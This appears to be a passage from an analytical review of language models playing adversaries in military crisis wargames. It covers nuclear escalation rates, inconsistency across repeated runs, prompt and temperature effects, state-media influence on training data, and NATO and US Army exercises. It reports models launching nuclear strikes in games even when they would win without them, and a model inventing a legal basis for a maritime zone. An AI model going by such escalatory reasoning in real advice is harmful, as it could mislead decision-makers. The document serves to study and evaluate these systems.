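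A realistic Red will sometimes repeat itself, because governments repeat their own mistakes. Repetition is a problem if Red would still make the same move after Blue had removed the reason for it.

### The language of the briefing

Models also sometimes recite text word for word. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 20-word phrases typical of Chinese news that the state scripts or curates. They gave commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and asked them to continue. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, has since found that newer models complete substantially more of them.

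The state-coordinated text is common in the kind of data developers train on. In an open collection of web pages, Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of the Chinese documents to it, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

The team trained the open model Llama 2 further on scripted news to see whether this text could change its answers. After 6,400 examples, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Commercial developers mix and filter their data differently, so the experiment shows a possible cause but doesn't measure how strongly it affects any commercial model.

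The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in English and in Chinese. Nine research assistants compared the answers in a common language, without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions on other subjects, their choices were about evenly split.

A further study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its rulers compared with answers in English. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, reports that the same team repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.5, and that the findings hold. Russia, Iran and North Korea are not among the 37 countries, so the evidence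 for the adversaries that Western planners usually study is mostly about China.

None of these studies used a wargame. League and Dawson point out that a more flattering description of a government doesn't necessarily lead to different moves on its behalf, and they suggest using wargames to test whether it does. There is some evidence that language can affect strategic choices. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, an earlier study found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

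A sponsor who wants a realistic China might run Red in Chinese. That could bring the model closer to how Chinese officials describe the world, or only closer to what Chinese newspapers print. What a leadership says publicly in a crisis may differ greatly from its private calculations, which rarely reach the web. English isn't neutral either, because a model playing Red in English draws more heavily on what English speakers have written about China. Running the same crisis in both languages would at least show whether Red's moves depend on the language.

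### When the same crisis gets a different answer

Inconsistency is hard to measure in free-form moves because two paragraphs can describe the same plan in different words. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) uses BERTScore, software that compares the meanings of words in context. BERTScore gives a pair of texts a similarity B, where 1 means they are identical, and the paper defines the pair's inconsistency as 1 − B.

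They first checked the measure on ordinary questions and answers. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average inconsistency of 0.08, and rearranging sentences produced 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping as much of the wording as possible produced 0.37. They therefore treated 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed at least partly in meaning.

They then tested five models, all now outdated, on a free-response version of the Taiwan crisis that Lamparth's team had used to compare models with experts. In each simulation, a model answered the same prompt 20 times, and the simulation's score was the average inconsistency across all 190 pairs of answers. They ran 20 simulations per model, and all five models scored well above what rewording alone would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most.

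A high score doesn't always mean that Red has changed its strategy. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73, one of the highest values. The first answer proposes talks through the United Nations, withdraws a damaged destroyer and sends no more troops for now. The second asks for a closed session of the UN Security Council, sets up a hotline, allows crews to use flares against harassing boats and spends $200 million on speeding up automated defences. The plans differ, and the defence spending could matter a great deal later. But both begin with diplomacy and neither opens fire, so a planner who only wanted to know whether the crisis would become a war might consider them the same.

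*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* gives a cruder but clearer measure because the models choose from fixed options. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options randomly reshuffled each time. The table shows how often all five answers to an escalation prompt agreed, and how often they included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear choice.

| Model | All five answers agree | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same prompt |
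|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Across all eight models, the five answers agreed on only 43% of the prompts. Of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, 78% came from prompts where it also gave non-nuclear ones. An officer who sat through one game with DeepSeek as Red could easily report a nuclear threat that wouldn't have occurred in the next. Gemini was the most consistent model but also chose actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

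Some variation in Red's play is desirable. The island's defenders in the opening example needed an adversary that sometimes attacked the port, and a real leadership might decide differently on a different day. Variation is a fault when it comes from something unrelated to the crisis, such as how a sentence in the briefing is phrased.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested the effect of phrasing separately, at a temperature of zero. They wrote 20 versions of the prompt that meant the same thing and compared the answers from four OpenAI models. The answers were significantly less inconsistent than in the main experiment, run at a temperature of 1, but still more inconsistent than the researchers would expect from answers with the same meaning. For most of the models, rewording had about as much effect as a temperature of 0.2. The abstract's claim that harmless rewording can have more effect than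 randomness is too strong, since the detailed results support it only for very low temperatures.

They also tried larger changes, using five different international crises and varying the model's role and the country it advised. The answers varied much more, which they again count as inconsistency because they assume all the versions call for the same decision. That assumption is doubtful for a model playing Red, because two countries in similar crises may have good reasons to act differently. A Red that gave the same answer for both might be showing stereotyped play. The score doesn't distinguish a useful response to a new situation from an arbitrary one.

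Replacing the countries' names with colours did not significantly change how inconsistent most of the models were. The names may still have affected the models' choices, because a model could be equally inconsistent as China and as "Green" while favouring different moves in each role.

A designer who lowers the model's temperature to make Red more consistent may also make it less escalatory. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a version of the eight-nation game with a small model from Mistral, ten times at each setting. When they cut the temperature from 1 to 0.01, the range of escalation scores per nation narrowed from about 1–12 to about 1–5, and the average fell by nearly half, from 6.37 to 3.33.

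## Experiments on where the escalation comes from and whether it can be changed

Escalation can't be a fixed property of a model if turning down one setting nearly halves the model's escalation score. A sponsor needs to know what causes it, because a tendency learned in training would affect every game the model plays, while a badly chosen rule would affect only the games that use it. Researchers have proposed three main explanations, but no experiment has yet tested all three together.

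### Training text, post-training or the game

Rivera and colleagues tentatively attributed the escalation to the models' training text. Scholars of international relations mostly study how nations escalate and write less about how they de-escalate, so a model trained on their work may also tend to escalate. The team left this hypothesis for later experiments to test.

Panda and Reddie develop the argument by pointing out that classic writers on nuclear strategy, such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, wrote about threats, commitment and resolve. Far less has been written about how to stop a nuclear war after limited use of nuclear weapons, or how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war. Governments add to the imbalance. Deterrence works only if adversaries believe the threats, so public doctrine overstates how willing states are to use nuclear weapons. Officials discuss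 their doubts in private, so those discussions don't become training text. Panda and Reddie want strategists to write more about restraint, partly so that future models will learn from it.

If escalation comes from the text a model draws on, models should escalate in most strategic games, whatever the rules, and a model that draws on different text should play differently.

Payne suggests that post-training may have taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, even when restraint was losing it the game, because human raters reward answers that seem helpful and harmless. Panda and Reddie credit Payne with nearly the opposite idea, that this training makes models escalate. Payne takes GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines as a sign that the training created a high threshold for escalation rather than a ban on it. If Payne is right, a model should escalate more before post-training than after it, but should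 still escalate after it when the pressure is high enough. Payne concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this, since other differences between the models could also explain the pattern.

League and Dawson suspect that the game itself causes the escalation. They predict that the same model will escalate or hold back depending on the goals it is given, and perhaps on whether it picks moves from a menu.

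These explanations are compatible. A model could learn to make threats from its training text, post-training could make it less likely to do so, and the game could determine when it still does.

GPT-4-Base, the model without post-training in Rivera and colleagues' study, is weak evidence for Payne's view of what models learn from strategic writing. It launched about 20 nuclear strikes per run, while GPT-4 launched none. But nuclear strikes made up only about 7% of its actions, roughly what random choice would produce, since 2 of the 27 actions on the menu were nuclear. Its choices weren't entirely random, because it sent messages much more often than chance would predict, but it followed instructions poorly.

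*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* gives stronger evidence that something inside the model matters, because it keeps the game the same and changes only the language. Nine models each advised a country on the last move of a ten-round contest over a resource. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and launching them won the game at once, with no retaliation. According to the prompt, the leadership expected to win, and there was no mention of civilians or morality.

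In a version where the country was certain to win without launching nuclear weapons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched them in 40% of 30 runs when the prompt was in English, but in none when it was in Japanese. When the two sides were level, its launch rate was 93% in English and 17% in Japanese. The paper suggests that Japanese text links nuclear weapons more closely to their victims. For example, Japanese has a prefix for things irradiated by the atomic bomb, used with words such as "piano" and "streetcar".

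That fits the training-text explanation, but post-training might also work differently in different languages. And five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language. GPT-5.2 launched at least 93% of the time in every version, although it had been cautious in Payne's games without deadlines. A rule that made launching decisive and without penalty apparently affected its choices more than the language did.

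### A border crisis with and without a goal

League and Dawson had read the earlier studies and expected their border game to escalate. They tried three cases:

1. **Both sides set their own goals.** They avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations that stopped short of an attack.
2. **Red gained new tactical nuclear weapons,** which tilted the balance slightly in its favour. Both sides again found ways out of the crisis, this time without any demonstrations.
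3. **Red had an explicit goal,** to resolve the dispute on its own terms. This time the crisis turned nuclear.

League and Dawson ran each case only a few times and don't report exact counts. Suppose there were three runs per case, with no nuclear use in the second case and nuclear use every time in the third. If the goal made no difference and three of those six runs would have involved nuclear use anyway, all three would fall in the third case by chance one time in twenty. The result is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it is weak evidence by itself.

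The game also differed from Payne's in that players had no assigned goals in the first two cases and wrote free-form moves in all three. Free-form moves clearly don't prevent nuclear use, since players in the third case wrote them and still used nuclear weapons. But they may have helped in the first two cases, because a player who writes its own move can propose a joint patrol or a particular mediator. Payne's menu did include a ceasefire proposal, but no model chose it.

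Rivera and colleagues had already run part of the missing comparison. In a check on their prompts, they removed the nations' goals but kept the menu of actions and the history between the countries, then ran GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0 ten times each. Removing the goals significantly reduced violent and nuclear actions by GPT-3.5, the only one of the three that had been taking many of them. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 had taken almost none even with the goals. The average escalation score did not change significantly for any of the models, which seems to count against League and Dawson, but that score consists largely of alliances, arms build-ups and similar moves.

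This modestly supports the idea that goals drive the worst escalation. The team tried seven changes to the prompt on three models, so about one of the 21 comparisons would look significant by chance.

Payne's transcripts also show models referring to their assigned roles and instructions. Each game named one side as the aggressor. In its game against itself, Claude cited that role and the instruction that "this opportunity may not come again" when it decided to threaten the other side's cities.

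The escalation must also depend on the models, because different models played the same game differently. In Payne's scenario about keeping allies loyal, Claude and Gemini reached a threat against cities and finished in 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2, given the same briefing and rules, played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

To separate the causes, League and Dawson propose an experiment with one scenario and one fixed version of a model, because companies sometimes update their models in the middle of a study. Players would either set their own goals or receive them from the game, and would either write their moves or pick them from a menu. This gives four combinations:

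| | Free-form moves | Menu moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Players set their own goals** | Like League and Dawson's first two cases | Not yet tested in their crisis |
| **The game sets the goals** | Like their third case | Closest to Payne's tournament |

Nuclear use should be higher across the bottom row if goals cause the escalation, and higher in the right-hand column if menus do. A high rate only in the bottom right would mean that both are needed. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. With 300, each comparison would be between two groups of 150 runs, which would measure a difference in nuclear use to within about 11 percentage points.

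High escalation rates in all four boxes would suggest that the escalation comes from the model. But because the experiment uses only one model, it couldn't show whether the training text or the post-training was responsible. To test the effect of training text, researchers could train an open model further on writing about restraint, much as Waight and colleagues did with scripted Chinese news, and run the same crisis before and after the added training.

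### Changing one rule at a time

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a much simpler game, which makes the effect of each rule easier to see. In every period, each player either attacks or does nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, a player's possible outcomes are attacking while the other does nothing, peace, a mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks.

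In the basic version, two copies of a model play without knowing how long the game will last. Chupilkin then added a third player, told the players the game would last exactly ten periods, or let them send public messages. The software stopped every game after ten periods, so telling the players the length changed only what they knew. Each of four models played each version 20 times. The table shows how many games ended in war.

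| Model | Basic game | Three players | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Both the game and the model affect how often war breaks out. Sonnet went from war in none of 20 games to war in all 20 because of one fact about the game's ending. In the basic game, with identical instructions, the war rate ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the model.

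The effect of a known end follows a standard argument in game theory called backward induction. In period 10 there is no future peace to protect, so attacking is better whatever the other side does. If both sides will attack in period 10, holding back in period 9 gains nothing, so they should attack in period 9 too, and so on back to the start. Several models wrote out this reasoning. Of the 80 wars in games with a known end, 60 began in period 1 and one in period 10.

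Chupilkin's game is a cleaner test of deadlines than Payne's tournament, where the games with deadlines also had different stories from those without. There, Claude's most escalatory move in a game was typically a threat against cities, with or without a deadline, but in Chupilkin's game a known end changed Claude Sonnet's play completely. A designer can't assume that a model will respond to deadlines in one game as it did in another.

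Merely mentioning a message channel in the prompt seems to have made the models less likely to attack, perhaps because it made the game look like one about cooperation. Players could read each other's messages only from period 2 onwards, but 51 of the 52 wars in the basic game and 33 of the 34 in the game with messages began in period 1. Almost the entire drop therefore happened before anyone had read a message. Chupilkin instead credits the messages with helping players signal their intentions and build trust.

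Designers need to be careful because a seemingly harmless line in a briefing can greatly affect how the model plays. Mentioning a hotline between Red and Blue, for example, might make Red less likely to escalate even if nobody ever uses it. Chupilkin's experiment had no human players, so it doesn't show whether people would react to the same line. Chupilkin also cautions that the results are not direct evidence of how states behave.

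### Turning the escalation down

Elbaum and Panter's July 2025 study focused on what an ordinary user could do about escalation rather than on its cause. Using Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario and the small open model Mistral-7B, they lowered the temperature and also tried three additions to the roughly 1,800-word prompt, each under 50 words.

The context prompt summarised a RAND review of research on escalation, with advice such as remembering that adversaries may misinterpret actions. The other two treatments changed what the model had to write privately before choosing its moves. In the planning version, it wrote a strategy that balanced the nation's objectives against the risk of provoking an unwanted response. It had to write "de-escalation strategies to reduce risk" in the de-escalation version. Elbaum and Panter ran each treatment ten times.

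| Treatment | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Context prompt | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Planning prompt | 4.61 | −28% |
| De-escalation prompt | 2.76 | −57% |

The de-escalation prompt also cut violent actions by more than 80%. Nuclear actions fell to zero from an average of 0.08 per nation per game, or about six across the ten games. Escalation still rose over the 14 days, but the final day's score was 6.5, compared with 11.1 under the original prompt.

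The de-escalation prompt worked best, unsurprisingly, since it instructed the model to plan for de-escalation just before choosing its moves. The context prompt gave the model relevant knowledge without setting a goal. It made little difference to the average score but narrowed the range from almost 12 points to 7.

The effect of temperature is harder to generalise. Suppose a model has only two options, attacking and waiting, and attacks with probability p at a temperature of 1. At temperature T, the probability becomes:

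p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

If p is 30%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces it to about 16%, and at 0.01 the model practically never attacks. If p is 70%, the same changes raise it to about 84% and practically 100%. Real moves involve many words and more than two options, but a lower temperature still makes a model do more of what it already tends to do. Mistral-7B became calmer, but a model inclined to attack could become more aggressive.

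Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that one model is a narrow basis for general conclusions. They chose a small one with little safety training because they expected it to escalate readily, which would make it a hard test of their methods. It doesn't seem to have done so. Its starting score of 6.37 was below the 9.8 that Rivera and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in the same scenario, and far below the 20.9 for GPT-3.5. If the scores are comparable, the study showed that the methods can reduce escalation in a model that already escalated fairly little. It didn't establish whether the same additions would restrain a newer and much larger model that is losing on the final turn.

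### A calmer Red and a more accurate one

From these results, Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They argue that the US government already uses these models and will continue to, so its staff need controls that cost nothing and require no technical training. For those staff, a tested prompt instruction is more useful than another warning from researchers who mainly advise caution.

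Elbaum and Panter say that some escalation is desirable and that developers should aim to match the model's advice to the user's needs. This argument is persuasive when the model advises Blue, since a commander who wants options short of war can reasonably ask for them.

A Red player's moves should match what the adversary would do, whether or not the user likes them, and the escalation score doesn't measure that. The de-escalation prompt cut posturing, such as forming alliances and building up forces, by more than 40%, which accounts for part of the drop in the score. A real rival might posture a great deal, and Blue may need practice dealing with it. Elbaum and Panter also note that the game doesn't measure whether nations achieve their objectives, so a nation that gave up on its aims could look like a success.

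A correction can get Red's average escalation rate exactly right and still leave the important error, which is in how Red responds to Blue's choices. Suppose the real adversary would escalate in 60% of cases if Blue moved troops to the border, and in 10% if Blue offered talks. The untuned model escalates in 70% of cases either way. Staff add a prompt that halves this to 35%. If Blue uses each option equally often, the real adversary's average is also 35%, so the tuned Red appears accurate. But Blue would still see no difference between the two options, even though moving troops is six times as likely to lead to escalation.

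Lowering the temperature can also remove moves that Blue needs to see. In the two-option example, a model that attacked 30% of the time might have matched the real adversary. At a temperature of 0.01, the same model would look steady and sensible, but Blue would never face the attack.

Because the result is so easy to change, citing it is a problem. Two sponsors could run the same crisis with the same model, one at a temperature of 1 and the other with the de-escalation prompt, and report very different adversaries. Settings that seem unrelated to escalation can also have a large effect. In the Japanese experiment, adding an instruction to reason in English raised Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 93%, although the prompt was already in English. If staff adjust such settings until Red seems reasonable, its behaviour will partly reflect their own idea of a reasonable adversary.

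Elbaum and Panter also suggest giving each simulated nation documents that match its real counterpart's doctrine and strategy, which comes closer to aiming for accuracy. This would at least replace a general wish for calm with information about a particular state. But their context prompt had the smallest effect of anything they tried, so a short summary of Russian doctrine might barely change how Red plays. A longer summary might make Red less accurate. If Panda and Reddie are right that governments overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, a Red that closely follows published doctrine will be more willing to use them than the government that wrote it.

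## Exercises in which people faced a model-run adversary

In November 2025, staff at the National Security Institute at George Mason University had a language model play Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries. Their prompt went beyond summarising Russian doctrine and gave the model a rough picture of how the Russian state makes decisions. The institute wanted to find out how well the model played, not to train the participants or grade their decisions. Wolfe reported the results in June 2026.

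### A drilling platform near Svalbard

The crisis begins when Russia anchors a drilling platform near the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard, with an escort from its Northern Fleet. The platform is inside Norway's exclusive economic zone, where Norway controls the natural resources. NATO has to work out whether the platform is a commercial venture, civilian infrastructure or a military encroachment, and neither side has complete information.

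In each turn, every country submitted its priorities, and the group then had thirty minutes to agree on a joint response by majority. If they could not agree, the alliance did nothing that turn, although countries could still act alone. Red could therefore stop NATO from acting for a turn by dividing its members.

Both sides made their opening moves at the same time. Over four more turns they responded to each other, while the gamemasters added new developments and intelligence. According to Wolfe's main text, the whole game covered about 24 hours, but an appendix gives 24 hours for each turn. The difference affects how to judge Red's restraint, because going five days without making a nuclear threat is more surprising than going one.

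### Weights, a penalty and adjustments of 0.1

The model was an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT, which Wolfe calls "ChatGPT 4.0". Each turn, the prompt instructed it to consider Russia's strategic priorities, the influence of different institutions and the risk of escalation. It then had to produce a single national decision, which could combine several actions, and a one-line summary of each institution's position.

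The prompt gave each institution a numerical weight, and Vladimir Putin's regime had the largest. The other institutions included the defence and foreign ministries and two intelligence services, the FSB and the SVR.

The penalty for escalation was the average of three risks: NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. Averaging can give a move that is likely to provoke NATO retaliation the same penalty as a move with a low risk on all three counts. For example, if each risk runs from 0 to 1, a move with a 0.9 risk of NATO retaliation and no other risks has a penalty of (0.9 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.3, and so does a move with a risk of 0.3 on each count.

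The weights could also change during play. If NATO used force, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1, and if the diplomatic backlash grew, the foreign ministry's rose by the same amount. A language model reads the weights as text and doesn't necessarily calculate with them, so raising one from 0.2 to 0.3 might affect its next move a lot or not at all, whereas the effect in an ordinary computer program would be predictable. Wolfe reports that the adjustments made no meaningful difference to how Red behaved from turn to turn.

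### Norway tries to board

During the game, Norway attempted to board and inspect the platform. The model responded with a package of five actions:

- armed Russian coast guard vessels to block the approach
- a formal protest at the UN Security Council
- an immediate ban on exports of Arctic crude oil
- staged media footage that presented the boarding as aggression
- covert underwater operations, which Russia could deny, to deter another attempt

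The package split the allied players. Some wanted to keep asserting Norway's rights, while others urged restraint because they feared NATO would lose the public argument. Another boarding attempt would give Russia more footage, but holding back would leave the platform where it was.

This is a good example of grey-zone pressure, which is coercion short of open conflict. The players' disagreement is useful evidence about the alliance, even if the real Russia would have responded differently. A planner could learn from it which governments worry most about public opinion and prepare an answer to the footage.

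Wolfe argues that the model forced the kind of difficult choices a human red team would have produced. But the game had no human red team, and a control cell could have written a similar package before play began. The model added the ability to write one within minutes of an unscripted move.

Some players said that Red's quick replies kept them under pressure. Part of that pressure was artificial, because a real government would need time to coordinate its diplomats, oil exporters, film crews and submarines. The specialists who reviewed the game complained that the simulated Russia carried out every package smoothly, without the supply problems, corruption and garbled reports that hamper the real one.

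Red also declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" and cited the 1974 SOLAS Convention, a treaty on safety at sea. The Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty doesn't provide for such zones. Wolfe lists the citation among the model's errors, but also counts an invented legal framework, apparently the same move, among its successes because it made the allies debate how to answer a baseless claim. Russian diplomats might misuse a treaty on purpose, but the model may have got the law wrong, and the players had no way to tell which they were seeing.

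Another, less defensible mistake came in the first turn, when the model offered Poland favourable terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland. The gamemaster checked for obvious errors but missed this one.

### Too logical for the Kremlin

Wolfe collected opinions from the players and from four outside specialists on Russia. They recognised much of the simulated Russia's behaviour, especially its preference for ambiguous, deniable actions and its mix of legal, economic and military pressure. It also behaved consistently from one turn to the next.

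The specialists' main criticism was that the model was too rational. It made no nuclear threats, sent none of the provocative personal signals associated with Putin and never reacted out of proportion. It also never arranged private contact between heads of state. One specialist called it logical and measured, qualities not always associated with the Kremlin. Another compared Russia's approach to a repeated game of chicken, in which a driver keeps going straight, expecting the other to swerve, and saw little of this in the model's play.

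The prompt could explain much of what they found missing.

| What the reviewers missed | What the prompt contained |
|---|---|
| Sudden, disproportionate acts | A penalty for the risks of escalating, but no cost for backing down |
| Putin's personal style | The greatest weight for the regime, but no description of Putin's temperament or appetite for risk |
| Sharp swings between restraint and aggression | Adjustments of 0.1 |
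| Aggressive operations by military intelligence | Weights for the FSB and SVR, but none for the GRU, the military intelligence service |
| A clear purpose behind Red's moves | No explicit strategic objective |
| Delays and confusion inside the state | Nothing, because the designers expected the model to supply them |

The first row matters most. The specialists said that Russian leaders often care more about avoiding humiliation than about material costs, and that they expect Western governments to prefer de-escalation. A leader who thinks this way sees danger in retreating and may see little danger in pressing on, but the prompt included only the dangers of pressing on. It also presented instability at home only as a reason for caution, although a leader who feared losing power might escalate to look strong.

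Wolfe also blames the model itself, arguing that off-the-shelf models tend towards rational, consensus-style answers. Earlier results offer some support for this. GPT-4 was also cautious in the university's 2023 game about Taiwan, and in Rivera and colleagues' eight-nation experiment it escalated mainly through posturing, somewhat like the steady pressure the attachés faced.

The institute could easily test these explanations by giving the model the position just after Norway's boarding attempt fifty times with the penalty and fifty times without it, then counting the nuclear threats and other drastic responses. If they appeared only without the penalty, the penalty in the prompt would be the likely cause. If they never appeared, the likely cause would be the model itself or something else in the prompt.

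### Pressure whatever NATO did

The players also noticed that Red seemed to keep up the pressure whatever NATO did. For a planner who wants to compare Blue's options, this may be a worse fault than being too calm.

Wolfe found that the model shifted pressure between military, economic and other areas in response to NATO, but also that its escalation sometimes appeared predetermined. Both could be true if NATO's moves affected the kind of pressure but not the amount. Norway would then have faced about as much pressure if it had left the platform alone, perhaps with more trade restrictions and fewer patrol boats. A single game can't test this, because NATO could follow only one course.

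The players also found Red's intentions hard to read, and Wolfe recommends making the model explain which alternatives it rejected and why. That would help an analyst after the game, but during play it could make Red less realistic, since an adversary doesn't normally explain its reasoning to its opponent. Real governments give each other clues through speeches, private messages and troop movements that intelligence services can watch. If Red produced more of these clues, Blue would have something to interpret without being told Red's reasoning.

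### Why a calm Russia is compatible with nuclear escalation elsewhere

Different incentives may explain why the Arctic game turned out differently from Payne's tournament, where models made nuclear threats or launched nuclear strikes in almost every game. Payne's rules rewarded escalation with territory, whereas the Arctic prompt penalised escalation and offered no points for winning.

The two crises also began under very different conditions. Payne's models chose from an escalation ladder, sometimes with one turn left in a game they were losing. The model playing Russia wrote its own moves in the first days or hours of a dispute over a drilling platform. It also had no explicit goal, and League and Dawson's border game turned nuclear only when Red had an explicit goal.

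The studies also measure different things: the tournament measured how far models escalated, while Wolfe's reviewers compared a model with their own idea of how Russia would act. A model could be too slow to make a nuclear threat on the first day of a crisis and still carry one out too readily on the last turn of a war it was losing.

### How much one game can support

Five decisions by Red are too few to establish what it would never do. If the real Russia would do something theatrical or disproportionate in one turn out of five, an accurate Red would still go five turns without doing so about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the real rate were one turn in two, that would happen only about 3% of the time. The reviewers' criticism is therefore strong only if such acts are very common, or if the reviewers would also have expected a back-channel message or public nuclear rhetoric in the same five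 turns.

The specialists apparently knew that they were reviewing an AI, and many people expect a machine to be "logical". They might have found a human red team's moves too tidy as well if they had read both sets without knowing which was which. Wolfe summarises their opinions without publishing ratings or saying how many agreed on each point, so a criticism could come from one specialist or from all four.

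Wolfe acknowledges that the experts' judgement stands in for real Russian behaviour and that the accuracy of a simulated adversary is inherently hard to validate. The proposed remedy, a profile of the leader with triggers such as a perceived humiliation, wouldn't remove that difficulty. If designers write the specialists' picture of Putin into the prompt and the specialists then find Red convincing, that shows only that the model can follow instructions, and the picture could still be wrong.

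The model was already old when the attachés played against it, and OpenAI has since released several generations of better ones. A newer model might make fewer mistakes about gas exports, and it might also be more or less cautious. Another team would need the full prompt to find out, and the institute's report doesn't include it.

### A staff college that corrected its enemy by hand

In the same month, 32 officers at the US Army Command and General Staff College in Kansas planned a campaign in the Indo-Pacific against a fictional enemy with forces comparable to their own. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) describes the event. Its six authors work or study at the college, and several were in the two groups that played.

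This game was more about military operations than national strategy, but it put officers against a language model. They entered their units' tasks and locations in a spreadsheet. The model, which had access to the scenario, US doctrine, descriptions of the enemy and tables of missile effectiveness, returned 800 to 1,200 words on what happened next, including the enemy's response. The same model therefore produced that response and determined how well it worked.

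The officers had to raise the enemy's lethality themselves because the model underestimated how many missiles a comparable opponent would fire in a salvo, and some of its estimates of losses were too optimistic. Earlier versions with fewer safeguards had favoured Blue to a degree the authors call unacceptable.

The officers could check a missile strike against the tables, but they had no comparable way to check whether the enemy would decide to launch one. Their corrections also let Blue's own planners control how dangerous Red was. These officers used that control to make their task harder, but officers eager to see their plan succeed might have left an optimistic estimate alone.

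The two groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams working by hand completed one or two. If nine is the total for both groups, as the wording suggests, each played four or five turns, roughly two to five times as many as a team working by hand. Small Wars Journal also gives a total of 900 turns by counting repeated random draws within each of the nine. Such draws can show how much luck might matter in a missile exchange, but they don't correct a bias in Red's choices.

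Speed clearly helped Blue on the sixth turn, when the model found a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had missed. Senior observers judged the final plans comparable to those of experienced headquarters. The article includes neither transcripts nor an independent assessment of Red's reactions, so it is evidence that models can speed up planning, but little evidence of how faithfully they can simulate an adversary.

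### Systems with an optional model-run Red

Cohen, writing in October 2026, knew of very few professional wargames that had used language models as independent players outside experiments. Software for doing so has existed since at least 2024, when Snow Globe was released. In Snow Globe, a person can take any seat through a web page that shows the prompt a model in that seat would have received. Hogan and Brennen suggest that someone could play against an AI adversary this way, or lead a staff of AI assistants.

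The program can run on a gaming laptop, so an organisation can keep a sensitive scenario on its own machines. It handles only text and can't run games that depend on exact positions on a complicated map. AI played every role in both published examples, so they provide no evidence about people playing against its simulated adversary.

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a large research centre that works for the US government, has built more ambitious systems. APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) describes a scenario with two Blue players and one Red, in which a person or a language model can take each seat. The players' decisions go into AFSIM, a military simulation of weapons and vehicles.

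Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025) describes two approaches developed by a Johns Hopkins laboratory. GenWar uses a language model to translate plain English into instructions for the simulation, which rejects physically impossible orders. SAGE (Strategic AI Gaming Engine) uses chatbots in place of human players, including those who would play an adversary's leaders. Former senior Pentagon officials were among its first testers in August 2025.

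The simulation can stop Red from carrying out impossible orders, but not from giving a feasible order that no Russian or Chinese leader would give. James Miller, an assistant director at APL and a former under secretary of defense, said that SAGE's mode for games among chatbots "loves to go off the rails" when no people are there to check it.

In October 2025, Johns Hopkins APL (2025) announced a laboratory called GenWar Lab, with AI agents that act as advisers and adversary leaders. It also planned to create adversary personas for future conflicts. In Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025), Kevin Mather, who leads the lab, said it wouldn't claim that AI players make optimal decisions, and spoke of "70% to 80% solutions" that help people learn faster. He cited no test behind these percentages, though they sound like a measure of accuracy.

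In the same article, Benjamin Jensen, the lead author of the CSIS benchmark on foreign policy decisions, warned that researchers haven't tested most commonly used models enough on strategy and statecraft. APL's published accounts don't compare its simulated leaders with real ones or with human red teams. Better evidence may be classified. Parts of the Defense Department and the intelligence community have asked for versions that run on classified networks with classified data about adversaries. Such data could supply information missing from public text, but outsiders couldn't check whether it made Red more accurate.

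### An opponent built to win

The Mindgame tournament uses a different kind of AI, an opponent from the company Strategy Robot that uses computational game theory. It generates possible courses of action, evaluates them against what the other side might do and adapts as the game unfolds. According to Harper, Marine Corps University scheduled the tournament to run online from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so it has no results yet. Members of the US military, government civilians and defence contractors could apply to play.

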